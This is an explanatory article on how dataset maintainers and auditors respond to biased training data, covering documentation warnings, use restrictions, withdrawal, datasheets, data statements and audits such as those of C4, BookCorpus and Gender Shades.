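# Documentation warnings, restricted use and withdrawal as responses to biased training data

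## Biased training data, dataset audits and the possible responses

Documentation warnings, use restrictions and withdrawal are ways to respond when someone finds bias in a training dataset, the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A model that recognises skin conditions, for example, learns from thousands of photographs, each labelled with a diagnosis. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The model therefore picks up whatever patterns the examples contain, including ones its builders would have rejected if they had noticed them.

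A dataset audit is a systematic examination of a dataset's contents, labels or origins. An auditor might count the women in a collection of faces, check a sample of labels by hand, or find out which websites the pictures came from. Auditors are often academics or journalists with no connection to the dataset. The maintainer is the person or organisation, such as a university laboratory or a company, that distributes the dataset and can change, restrict or withdraw it. A downstream user is anyone who trains, tests or builds something with a dataset that others made. Much of the difficulty in responding to a fault arises because the auditor who finds it does not control the dataset, and the maintainer has little control over downstream users who have already downloaded it.

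### Reuse and derivatives

Good datasets are slow and expensive to make, so researchers borrow them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this borrowing between 2015 and 2020 using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links machine-learning papers to the datasets they use. They sorted the papers into 133 task communities, such as face recognition and translation. In more than half of these communities, researchers used a dataset built for another task at least 57.8% of the time. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on data made for that task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in the sample. A fault in one popular dataset can therefore affect much of a field, including many researchers working on problems the dataset wasn't designed for.

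Datasets also stay in use for a long time. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 papers on fairness in machine learning. The most common dataset, which appeared in 118 of the papers, was Adult, which holds answers to a US population survey from March 1994. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, similarly describe how the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset came from a medical study but has been used thousands of times by machine-learning researchers as a practice exercise.

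People also make derivatives from existing datasets: copies, subsets, relabelled versions and trained models. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 83 popular datasets for post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and solve problems. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links, and faults had spread unintentionally along those links. For example, a dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test for AI models. Its makers had never added that test, but the questions were already in an upstream source. Leaked test questions are not a form of bias, but prejudiced labels can spread between datasets in the same way.

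Datasets also reach applications through the models trained on them. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the image dataset ImageNet-1K to 243 models and, through them, to 1,709 applications. This is probably an undercount, since only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, declare their training data. Links between datasets are even harder to find. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports them for only 68 of 2,406 datasets. A maintainer who found a fault in a dataset would therefore have no list of all the downstream users to warn.

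### Four kinds of bias

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) follows an international standard in defining data bias as a property of data that, if unaddressed, leads to AI systems that perform better or worse for different groups. Audits of tabular data and medical images look mostly for the three faults named in the title. Audits of large image collections have also looked for demeaning content.

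A group is under-represented when it is missing from the data or appears too rarely for a model to learn about it. For example, a speech recogniser's 5,000 hours of training recordings might include ten hours from people over seventy.

Label bias means that the labels encode prejudice. Suppose a school district trains a model to predict misconduct, using records from teachers who reported Black pupils for behaviour they overlooked in white pupils. Even if every record is authentic, the model will learn the teachers' double standard.

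Demeaning categories or content cause another kind of harm. If an image collection labels a photograph of a stranger with an insult, a model can score perfectly against that label and repeat the insult each time. Such categories are not rare. ImageNet's maintainers reviewed its 2,832 categories for people and judged 1,593 to be potentially offensive, according to *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022).

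Proxies are variables that stand in for race, sex or another protected attribute. A university might delete sex from its application records but keep the name of each applicant's school. If many of the schools admit only girls, a model can still infer the sex of many applicants.

The distinctions matter because the faults do different amounts of damage and need different remedies. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. Their main measure was the equal-opportunity gap. Among people who truly belong in the favourable class, this is the share the model correctly identifies in the advantaged group minus the share it correctly identifies in the disadvantaged group. On the Adult data, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women began at 0.08. Removing 80% of the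 women from the training data raised it only to 0.09, while removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect as removing every woman, and relabelling all the high-earning women raised the gap to 0.55.

Proxies for the protected attribute made label bias worse. To measure their strength, the team trained a second model to guess the attribute from the other columns, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records. In COMPAS, even the most extreme relabelling did not significantly change the gap. A model that cannot easily tell who belongs to the disadvantaged group applies the bad labels to everyone, so predictions get worse for both groups and the gap stays narrow.

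These results have limits. The test records were random samples of the original datasets, so any prejudice in the original labels remained in the test. All the models made simple classifications, so the results are weak evidence about systems that generate text or images. Still, the experiments are evidence against the common response of answering every finding of bias by collecting more records from the neglected group. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it with a fifth of its favourable labels wrong, although most of those differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

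### What can be done with a biased dataset

There are six possible responses when an audit finds a fault in a dataset. From mildest to most severe, they are publishing a warning, restricting use, repairing the data, replacing it, recommending against its use, and withdrawing it. This ranking is rough, and maintainers sometimes combine several responses.

A documentation warning is a statement accompanying a dataset that names a known defect or a use to avoid. The maintainer can write one in an afternoon, sometimes within a datasheet or data statement, the standard forms for describing a dataset. A hosting platform can put one on its own pages. An auditor can publish the same words in a paper, but cannot place them where people download the data. Because a warning takes nothing away from users, it works only if they read it and act on it. Fabris and colleagues give a discouraging example.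 German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, has a variable that researchers commonly read as sex. Documentation from 2019 shows that nobody can reliably recover sex from it, yet they cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used it as the protected attribute. The researchers who used it had either missed the correction or disregarded it.

A use restriction is a licence term or access control that allows some uses and forbids others. Only the maintainer or rights holder can impose one. Someone then has to vet applicants and pursue breaches, and honest researchers lose time. The main weakness is enforcement. Many datasets of people come with a request for non-commercial use only, but *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that their creators cannot enforce it once third parties have the files. Derivatives weaken restrictions further. Jewitt and colleagues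 traced chains from dataset to model to application and found that each category of licence with real obligations survived in fewer than 7% of them.

Repairing a dataset means deleting or relabelling the faulty part. The maintainers of ImageNet did this in 2019, when they removed more than 600,000 images in potentially offensive categories. Repair takes a great deal of checking and is not always possible. The makers of Tiny Images, another large image collection, concluded that their pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones. Repair also breaks comparison with earlier results, so San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, want a version number on every corrected benchmark, or standard test of AI models. They point out that benchmarks are easier to correct than training data because developers can run a corrected test on existing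 models at once. Correcting training data does not change a finished model until someone trains it again. Outsiders can repair a copy of a dataset, but they cannot make anyone switch to it. Researchers found that up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets, had duplicates in the training portion, and they published a cleaned version. Luccioni and colleagues report that the original stayed in use, though the fault in this case was one of quality rather than bias.

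Anyone with enough money can build a replacement dataset. IBM released more diverse training data after Gender Shades, an independent audit of commercial face-analysis systems, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Replacement has the highest initial cost of the six responses because all the data must be collected and labelled afresh. Users of the old dataset must then be persuaded to switch, and figures from Koch and colleagues suggest this is hard. In most task communities, most of the different datasets in use were created within the community, but papers were concentrated on datasets imported from elsewhere.

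A non-use recommendation advises people to stop using a dataset, or to use it only to teach about its faults. Anyone can issue one without permission, but nobody is obliged to follow it. Those who do must find a substitute and give up direct comparison with older work. For benchmarks, San Joaquin and colleagues propose that government agencies and industry bodies publish lists of tests to avoid, partly because some datasets no longer have a maintainer who could act. They expect resistance from developers who have earlier results, software and reputations to protect.

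Withdrawal is the maintainer's decision to stop distributing a dataset; some writers call it retraction or deprecation. A hosting platform can take down its own copy, and a court or rights holder can sometimes force the maintainer to withdraw the dataset. Withdrawal denies access to careless users but also to careful ones, such as researchers who want to check the audit. Luccioni and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a sealed copy for research, legal evidence and the historical record. Withdrawal also does not remove copies or derivatives that have already spread. The makers of Tiny Images took it offline in 2020 and asked everyone to delete their copies, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both derived from it, remained in circulation.

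An outside auditor can carry out few of these responses. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, observes that no standard procedure exists for auditing, updating or removing a dataset, and that much is left to its creators. Auditors can publish findings, recommend changes and press for them. Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020), the audit that led to the end of Tiny Images, closes with a demand that curators be held accountable for what they create. The appeal was unusually effective, though others chose the remedies. Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, credits the work with the withdrawal of Tiny Images, the blurring of faces in ImageNet, and the creation of PASS, an image dataset that contains no people. Birhane co-wrote the audit, so this is not an independent account of its influence, but the makers of Tiny Images did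 announce the withdrawal in direct response to it.

### Bias and the other reasons for withdrawal

Blurring faces protects privacy but does not fix an insulting category or a missing group. Bias and privacy are easy to confuse because the same audit often raises both. Privacy concerns what a dataset reveals about people, consent concerns whether they agreed to be in it, and illegality covers breaches of copyright, data protection or other law. Fabricated data are records that somebody invented. A collection of faces could be balanced by sex and skin colour without anyone in it having agreed to take part, and a survey could have everyone's signed consent and still carry prejudiced labels.

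The appropriate remedy depends on what is wrong with the data. A warning may help users work around a gap in the data, but it cannot make up for missing consent. Rebalancing cannot fix fabricated records, and the closest precedent for handling them is the retraction of journal articles. The law also gives some complainants more leverage than others. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, on copyright grounds, but auditors who have found only bias rarely have such a direct way to force a withdrawal.

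Maintainers do not always give the real reason, which makes withdrawals hard to classify. Luccioni and colleagues examined six well-known datasets that their makers had withdrawn or cut back. Critics had attacked ImageNet and Tiny Images for offensive categories and content. The trouble with the other four lay elsewhere:

- MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, included private individuals who had not consented.
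- Duke MTMC, a set of surveillance footage, broke the university's research-ethics rules.
- MegaFace may have violated an Illinois law on biometric data.
- HRT Transgender drew on YouTube videos without their creators' consent.

Microsoft said it removed MS-Celeb-1M because its research challenge was over, and the MegaFace team cited the burden of upkeep shortly after a newspaper investigation. Tiny Images is the only one of the six datasets whose makers withdrew it outright and publicly named bias as a reason.

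## How datasheets and data statements are meant to change what users do

When a dataset with a known fault stays in circulation, its documentation is the natural place for a warning. In early 2018, machine-learning researchers had no standard way to document a dataset, but two groups each proposed one that year. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for documenting any kind of dataset. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) provides a form for documenting collections of speech and text. Both proposals are based on the assumption that people will make better decisions about using a dataset if they know what is in it and where it came from.

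### The parts of a datasheet

The idea for datasheets comes from electronics. A capacitor manufacturer publishes a sheet for each product with its operating temperature, tolerances and test results, and an engineer uses it to check whether the part will survive in a particular circuit. Gebru and colleagues wanted a similar document, typically three to five pages long, for every dataset. It would help users judge whether the data suited a task, and help anyone reading a model's test score interpret it. It would also make the dataset's creators consider things they might otherwise overlook.

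The first draft put many of the questions about bias and consent in a separate group on law and ethics. Gebru and colleagues later rearranged them, and the revised datasheet has seven parts:

- Motivation covers why the makers built the dataset, who they were and who paid.
- Composition covers what each example contains, how many examples there are and whether they represent some larger population. It also covers known errors, offensive material and the share of each age group, sex or other subpopulation.
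- Collection process covers how and when the makers obtained the data, what they paid the people who did the work, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling covers what the makers altered or discarded, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses covers what people have done with the dataset, what else they could do with it and what they should avoid.
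- Distribution covers the licence, any fees and other legal restrictions.
- Maintenance covers who looks after the dataset, how to contact them, where they list errors and how they announce changes.

The datasheet question that most directly prompts a warning is in the section on uses: "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Another question in that section covers anything in the dataset's composition or collection that might affect later uses, including by causing unfair treatment of a group. The maintenance questions matter when someone finds a fault after release, because the maintainer can pass an audit's findings on to existing users only if there is some way to send them corrections.

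Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. Researchers use it to test software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. The pictures came from online news stories, so the collection reflects who was in the news. Its makers released no demographic breakdown, but in 2014 Han and Jain, at Michigan State University, published one based on crowd workers' judgements, three for each image. By these judgements, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White and 1.57% were aged 20 or under.

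The prototype datasheet spreads its warning about this imbalance across several sections. Gebru and colleagues give the percentages under composition. Under collection process, they trace the pictures to news sites and point out that many groups have few examples. At the end, under "Any other comments?", they list the potential biases: most of the people appear to be male and White, very few are under 20, and the face-detection software that picked out the pictures may make systematic errors by race, gender or age. Under uses, they advise against high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

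A police department would find a clear answer in this datasheet, but someone building an app to sort school photographs would have a harder time. The app may not seem high-stakes, and the plainest statement about the shortage of young faces is in the closing comments. The question about unfair treatment is a more obvious place to look, but its answer is that there is "minimal risk for harm". The percentages also don't show how much worse a model will perform on children, which can only be found by testing the model.

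### What a data statement adds

Bender and Friedman based data statements on a practice in psychology and medicine, where researchers have to describe their study participants. They were especially concerned about software that learns from one population's language and then has to handle another's.

Bender and Friedman's original data statement has nine fields. The curation rationale explains which texts the makers chose and why. Language variety identifies the dialect as well as the language. The speaker demographic describes the people whose words are in the data, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class, and the annotator demographic gives similar details about the people who labelled it. Speech situation covers the time, place and intended audience, while text characteristics covers genre and topic. Recording quality applies to audio and video. The last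 two fields are one for other information and an appendix for the data statements of any source datasets. Bender and Friedman also wanted every paper that used the data to include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

One of their worked examples shows how the demographic fields can expose a bias. It describes about 19,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected to study automatic hate speech detection. The tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, and the curators thought most writers were probably white. Some labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers, about whom the curators knew only the country of residence. Others came from 16 experts recruited for their understanding of feminism. Eleven of the experts gave their ethnicity as white European, two as East Asian, two as Middle Eastern or Turkish, and one as South Asian. Only one was a native speaker of English, along with Danish.

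Suppose an American company wants to train a filter on these labels and many of its customers are Black. With only the tweets and labels, its engineers would have no reason to hesitate. From the data statement, they could see that none of the experts was Black and that nearly all had learned English as a foreign language. They might then suspect that the labels treat some harmless slang as abuse, and ask Black annotators to relabel a sample before training the filter. They could also see from the field on topics that the racist tweets are mostly about Islam, so the filter might miss other kinds of racism.

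The demographic details give reasonable grounds for suspicion, though not proof. Good evidence for this comes from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which presents 45,000 labels from nearly 1,500 people on four language tasks. Annotators' backgrounds influenced their decisions across the tasks, and on the more subjective ones the researchers regarded the differences as valid differences of view. Many datasets conceal such differences by giving only an average label, which tends to reflect the majority's view, according to research summarised in *MOS-Bias* (2026). A data statement at least shows whose views went into the average, though not which labels a different group would have changed.

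In May 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries tried the form at an online workshop, most of them on datasets they had brought. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe using the results, and a comparison with datasheets, to expand the form from nine fields to 15. They merged speech situation with text characteristics, widened recording quality to include problems such as errors in scanned text, and replaced the appendix with a field for documentation of source datasets. The seven new fields are a header, an executive summary, preprocessing, limitations, metadata, ethical review and a glossary.

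Limitations is the most important addition for warnings, because the original form had no dedicated place for them, but its instructions are surprisingly gentle. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) uses imperatives for what writers must do, "should" for what is strongly advised, and "we recommend" for one good option among several. Describing unresolved problems falls under "should", while giving precautions for future users falls only under "we recommend". A maintainer can therefore follow every imperative and every "should", and describe a gap in detail, without telling users what to avoid.

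Other formats differ mainly in length and audience. Dataset nutrition labels, modelled on food labels, give experts and non-experts a brief standard summary, which takes less time to read but leaves less room to explain a fault. A later version added intended uses. Data cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, arrange the information in layers of increasing detail for readers with different jobs. They are not the same as dataset cards, which are the description pages on hosting platforms.

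### Documentation written afterwards

Outsiders can also write a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues compiled the one for Labeled Faces in the Wild from published papers and websites, and the dataset's maintainers later posted their own disclaimer. The guide to data statements allows for outside authors by listing them separately from the dataset's curators. Outside authorship is useful to auditors when a dataset has no documentation for them to correct.

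Users can still recover some of the missing facts from the files. Anyone can count the images, or pay people to judge the faces as Han and Jain did, although this records how strangers perceive a person, not how that person identifies. Users cannot recover the annotators' pay, instructions or doubts from the finished labels. In their datasheet for the face collection, Gebru and colleagues had to answer "unknown" to the questions about ethical review and whether the people pictured had received any notice. They also wrote a datasheet for a collection of movie reviews, but could not establish who had gathered the data, when, or, most importantly for a bias warning, whether it put any social group at a disadvantage.

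Reconstruction also introduces mistakes. The prototype datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another.

Asking a dataset's makers helps if they are still reachable. Bender and Friedman wrote the hate-speech statement from conversations with Waseem in early 2018, a little over two years after the tweets were collected. Those conversations produced precise details about the 16 experts but almost nothing about the crowdworkers. People also forget what they did not write down. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reports that reconstructing such information later can be slow and error-prone.

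Documentation written promptly can still be incomplete, because sometimes the dataset's makers never had the information. The data statement in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which covers social-media comments in South Asian languages and English, identifies the speakers only by language. The makers assumed that many were Indian or Bangladeshi but said they had no data to support this. The makers of a German hate-speech dataset, described in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), assumed that journalists had written most of their newspaper sentences, but then found some that looked more like readers' comments.

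When the writers of a data statement do not know the demographics of a dataset's speakers, Bender and colleagues tell them to say so. They prefer estimates from surveys of the wider population, such as studies of who edits Wikipedia, to software that guesses gender from names. Stating what is unknown can also warn users. A company that needs recordings of elderly speakers, for instance, would learn that nobody can confirm the dataset contains any.

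### Four theories of change

A datasheet does not alter the data, so it can only help through the people who write or read it. Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy organisation, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting data, models or AI systems and 22 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. They found four theories of change, or explanations of how documentation could lead to better results.

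The simplest theory is that documentation informs people downstream, who then choose more suitable data or add a safeguard. Bender and Friedman illustrate it with an imaginary hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts an American system for spotting disease outbreaks on Twitter. One component is meant to discard tweets that are not in English, but it learned English from edited American and British text, so it discards most of the relevant Nigerian tweets too, and doctors order unnecessary tests as a result. If every component had come with a data statement, the hospital's staff could have noticed the mismatch and asked for a different component, but only if they had read the statements.

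Documentation could also help teams talk to each other. A designer who has read a summary can ask the engineers better questions, and the engineers learn what the designer needs to know. Both the writers and the readers of the documentation benefit, but only if they can have this conversation. Winecoff and Bogen note that this is much harder when a model comes from another organisation. People who download a public dataset usually face the same difficulty.

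Another theory is that documentation prompts ethical reflection. Readers who see who is in the data may think about whom a model could harm. Boyd has tested this effect in an experiment with machine-learning engineers. The people who write the documentation may be better able to act on such thoughts, if they consider its questions early enough. In the German hate-speech project, six of the seven annotators were between 18 and 29. A team that tallies ages during recruitment can still look for older annotators, but just before publication it can only report the gap.

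The broadest theory is that documentation improves an organisation's work in general. Developers who must justify a decision in writing may take more care over it. Good records also stop teams from repeating failed experiments, give auditors something to check and help new staff learn the job. These benefits go mostly to the organisation that keeps the records, and they may take years to appear.

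By the time an auditor finds bias in a dataset that is already in use, its makers have chosen their sources and paid their annotators, so writing documentation comes too late to affect those decisions. Writing a warning might make them more careful next time, but it doesn't change the copies other people already have. What happens to those copies depends on the people who read the warning.

The evidence for all four theories is thin. Winecoff and Bogen found little that directly connects documentation with better outcomes. They chose publications for relevance and did not search exhaustively, so they may have missed some studies. But for 26 of the 37 frameworks, including datasheets and the original data statements, the only evaluation they list is a feasibility analysis, in which someone fills in the form for a real or hypothetical case. This can show that the form is usable, but not that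 anyone behaves differently after reading it. McMillan-Major and colleagues themselves list whether data statements reduce bias as an open research question.

### From a warning to a changed decision

A warning can change what a user does only if someone writes it and it stays with the copy that the user obtains. The user must then read it, understand it and act on it, perhaps by choosing other data or by testing the model on the neglected group.

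People often don't prioritize writing the warning. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners see documentation as less relevant to promotion than product work. Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet, and Gebru and colleagues expected some to worry about legal trouble or bad publicity.

Warnings are hardest to keep attached to derived datasets. The original data statement required anyone who built on an existing dataset to attach the source's statement as an appendix. The newer guide calls only for a link to the immediate source. If dataset C comes from B, and B comes from A, a user of C may have to follow two links to find a warning about A. Because links can break, Bender and colleagues tell writers to include enough detail for each statement to stand alone. They also want a link and the executive summary in every paper about the dataset and in the documentation of every system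 trained on it.

That summary helps readers in a hurry, but it need only cover the dataset's purpose, languages and size, so someone who stops there can miss the warning. Those who read on may not understand the technical terms, or may interpret a phrase like "high stakes" differently from its author. Others will understand the warning but have no power to change the deadline or the choice of data.

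The chance that a warning works is the product of the chances at each step:

P(changed practice) = P(written) × P(attached | written) × P(read | attached) × P(understood | read) × P(acted on | understood)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If each of the five steps has a one-in-two chance of succeeding, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Among 1,000 users spread over many faulty datasets, about 31 would change what they do.

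It is more realistic to assume that some steps succeed more often than others. With invented chances of 90% that a warning is written, 80% that it is attached to the data, 40% that it is read, 70% that it is understood and 50% that it is acted on, about 10% of users would change their practice. If every warning were written, this would rise to only 11%. Doubling the share of users who read it would raise it to 20%. A campaign for more datasheets could therefore achieve very little if few people open them.

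The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps are related. If 20% of users read every warning and act on it, and everyone else does neither, then multiplying the overall rate of reading by the overall rate of action gives 4%, when the true share who do both is 20%. Surveys that measure each step separately, in different groups of people, can produce this error.

### The debate about disclosure

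Legal scholars have long argued about similar problems with loan agreements, privacy notices and medical consent forms. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2014) argue against mandated disclosure in general, meaning laws that require one party to give another information before a decision. Such laws succeed only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and ordinary people read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people often have good reasons not to do so, because the documents are long and far too numerous, and few decisions seem to justify the effort. Lawmakers still choose disclosure because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition, and it can take the place of rules that would do more.

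Part of this argument applies to datasets. A developer who combines 50 sources, each with a datasheet of three to five pages, has 150 to 250 pages to read. Machine-learning engineers are better equipped to understand a datasheet than most borrowers are to understand a mortgage, but their expertise does not give them more time to read the documentation.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already partly replied in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agree that many disclosure schemes fail, but argue that a scheme can work even if most people don't read the original documents, because journalists, analysts and campaigners can read them and pass on a simpler message. Having to disclose can also change how an organisation behaves. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. Few neighbours studied the figures, but environmental groups and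 reporters did, and some companies cut their emissions. But because the companies supplied the figures themselves, part of the reported decline may reflect changes in how they measured or counted.

Intermediaries may also use a dataset's documentation. Bender and colleagues expect regulators, procurement officers and advocates for affected communities to consult data statements. A conference reviewer who knows about a warning can challenge authors who never opened the datasheet, so one informed reviewer can make up for many users who did not read it.

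Gebru and colleagues explain that manufacturers of electronic parts publish datasheets partly because customers won't buy a part without one, and partly because a manufacturer that has not ruled out a dangerous use may be liable for the damage. Dataset creators face less pressure to write documentation, because most public datasets are free, people download them with or without documentation, and harmful decisions are difficult to trace back to the training data. Gebru and colleagues did not expect voluntary documents to be enough. They point out that most American motorists were reluctant to wear seat belts even after the law made carmakers install them, and they conclude that AI will probably need both regulation and public campaigns.

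Bender and Friedman recognised that compulsory documentation could also do harm. In another of their imagined scenarios, the main professional association for language technology makes data statements a condition of publication in 2028. The number of papers from under-represented regions falls sharply, partly because papers with missing or inadequate statements face rejection before review. Other researchers stop making new datasets and reuse old ones, whose statements they can copy.

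## What auditors found and which response they recommended

Between 2018 and 2022, outside researchers audited several of the most heavily used machine learning datasets, including collections of web pages, novels, faces, census answers, criminal records and loans. None of the auditors asked a maintainer to take a dataset offline. Their advice ranged from using the data with care to replacing it, and often depended on what the user wanted to do.

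### Warnings and better documentation

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train language models such as Google's T5. Its makers started with a copy of part of the web from April 2019 and removed what they considered unusable. One filter deleted every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

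*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter to see what had been removed. The filter cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%. But it removed 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained. This is probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

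The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of these and judged 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The filter therefore deleted most of the pages in that sample correctly, but it also deleted discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

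The filter removed text in some dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used software that estimates which variety of English a text is written in. By its estimates, the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so its estimates for web pages are rough, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily.

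Dodge and colleagues recommended that anyone who builds a dataset from the web should document which websites the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. They also advised against filtering web text with lists of banned words. They did not discourage people from using C4. Rebuilding it from the makers' scripts cost thousands of dollars, so they made it easier to obtain by putting three versions online, including the one without the word filter. They also opened a public page where users could report further faults.

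Switching to the version without the word filter would solve only part of the problem. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in C4. If the filter removed 42% of such documents, restoring them would raise the share to only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must come from earlier steps, such as copying pages from the web or using software to select the ones in English. A developer who needs a model to handle this dialect would have to find more text elsewhere.

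Dodge and colleagues also looked for prejudice in the text that remained. In paragraphs mentioning Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning Arab people. A question-answering model built on T5 showed a bias in the same direction when they gave it 294,000 questions that asked it to choose between ethnic groups. The difference in wording was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent from Al Jazeera's, so a developer might reduce it by choosing sources carefully. The researchers acknowledged that they had not shown the text caused the model's bias, and they expected that controlling many kinds of bias at once in this way would be very hard.

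BookCorpus also received a warning, but a much vaguer one. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected it from Smashwords, a website for self-published ebooks, and developers used it to train influential language models, including Google's BERT. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provided a datasheet for it several years after its release. Bandy and Vincent found that its 11,038 books included only 7,185 different ones. Romance made up 26.1% of the collection, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords. The researchers worried that models could learn gender stereotypes from some of these novels, such as one tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female", but they did not train a model to check.

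In the datasheet's answer about unsuitable tasks, Bandy and Vincent say researchers should use BookCorpus "with caution for any task" and leave a fuller answer to later work. Elsewhere they give more practical advice, recommending that researchers select a subset of the books that suits the task and deals with the duplicates and skewed genres. Their other main concern was copyright, because many of the books carried notices forbidding redistribution. This is a legal problem rather than a form of bias, and selecting books by genre would not fix it.

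By then the makers had stopped offering BookCorpus and were telling visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent could obtain the original files only through a security flaw in the makers' website. Other people had built a replica, BookCorpusOpen, in which romance had fallen to 18.0%. But the replica overrepresented books about Islam, with 229 compared with 154 about Christianity, although Smashwords as a whole listed about twice as many books on Christianity as on Islam. These figures count books by subject, so they do not show which religion the writers favoured.

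Together, the two audits also show how a repair can introduce bias. Bandy and Vincent searched BookCorpus for the offensive words used to filter C4 and found matches in 537,878 different sentences. Some were hateful or pornographic, while others were ordinary swearing. Bandy and Vincent cautioned that a listed word does not necessarily make a sentence offensive. A user who cleaned BookCorpus by deleting every match could repeat the mistake made in filtering C4.

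### More balanced data and results for each group

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face-analysis software, recommended more inclusive test data and separate results for each group. It examined two benchmarks. IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, contained pictures of 500 public figures. Adience, a collection for testing software that guesses age and gender, contained pictures of 2,284 people. The auditors classified each person's skin type from one picture, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, and counted types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker.

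Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the people the auditors could classify in Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people. With so few people, one mistake changes the group's error rate by about 4.5 percentage points, so the benchmark could not measure that rate precisely.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used it to test three commercial products that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

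An overall score can hide a difference of this size, because it is an average weighted by each group's share of the pictures:

overall error = sum of (group's share × group's error rate)

Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, 6.0% of darker-skinned men, 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. On the new benchmark, this gave an overall error of 6.3%. If the error rates had been the same on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, the overall figure would have been:

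(0.044 × 20.8%) + (0.160 × 6.0%) + (0.202 × 1.7%) + (0.594 × 0%) ≈ 2.2%

The same product would have seemed almost three times as accurate, without making any fewer mistakes on the people it served worst.

Buolamwini and Gebru called for inclusive benchmarks, accuracy reports for each subgroup, and information on the demographic make-up of training and test data. They did not tell researchers to abandon IJB-A or Adience. Their results are good evidence that an unbalanced benchmark can conceal failure, but weaker evidence about the cause of the failure, because none of the companies described its training data. Differences in photographic quality between countries might also have played a part, so the auditors looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many people of each skin type. Every error Microsoft's product made on those portraits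 was on a darker-skinned woman.

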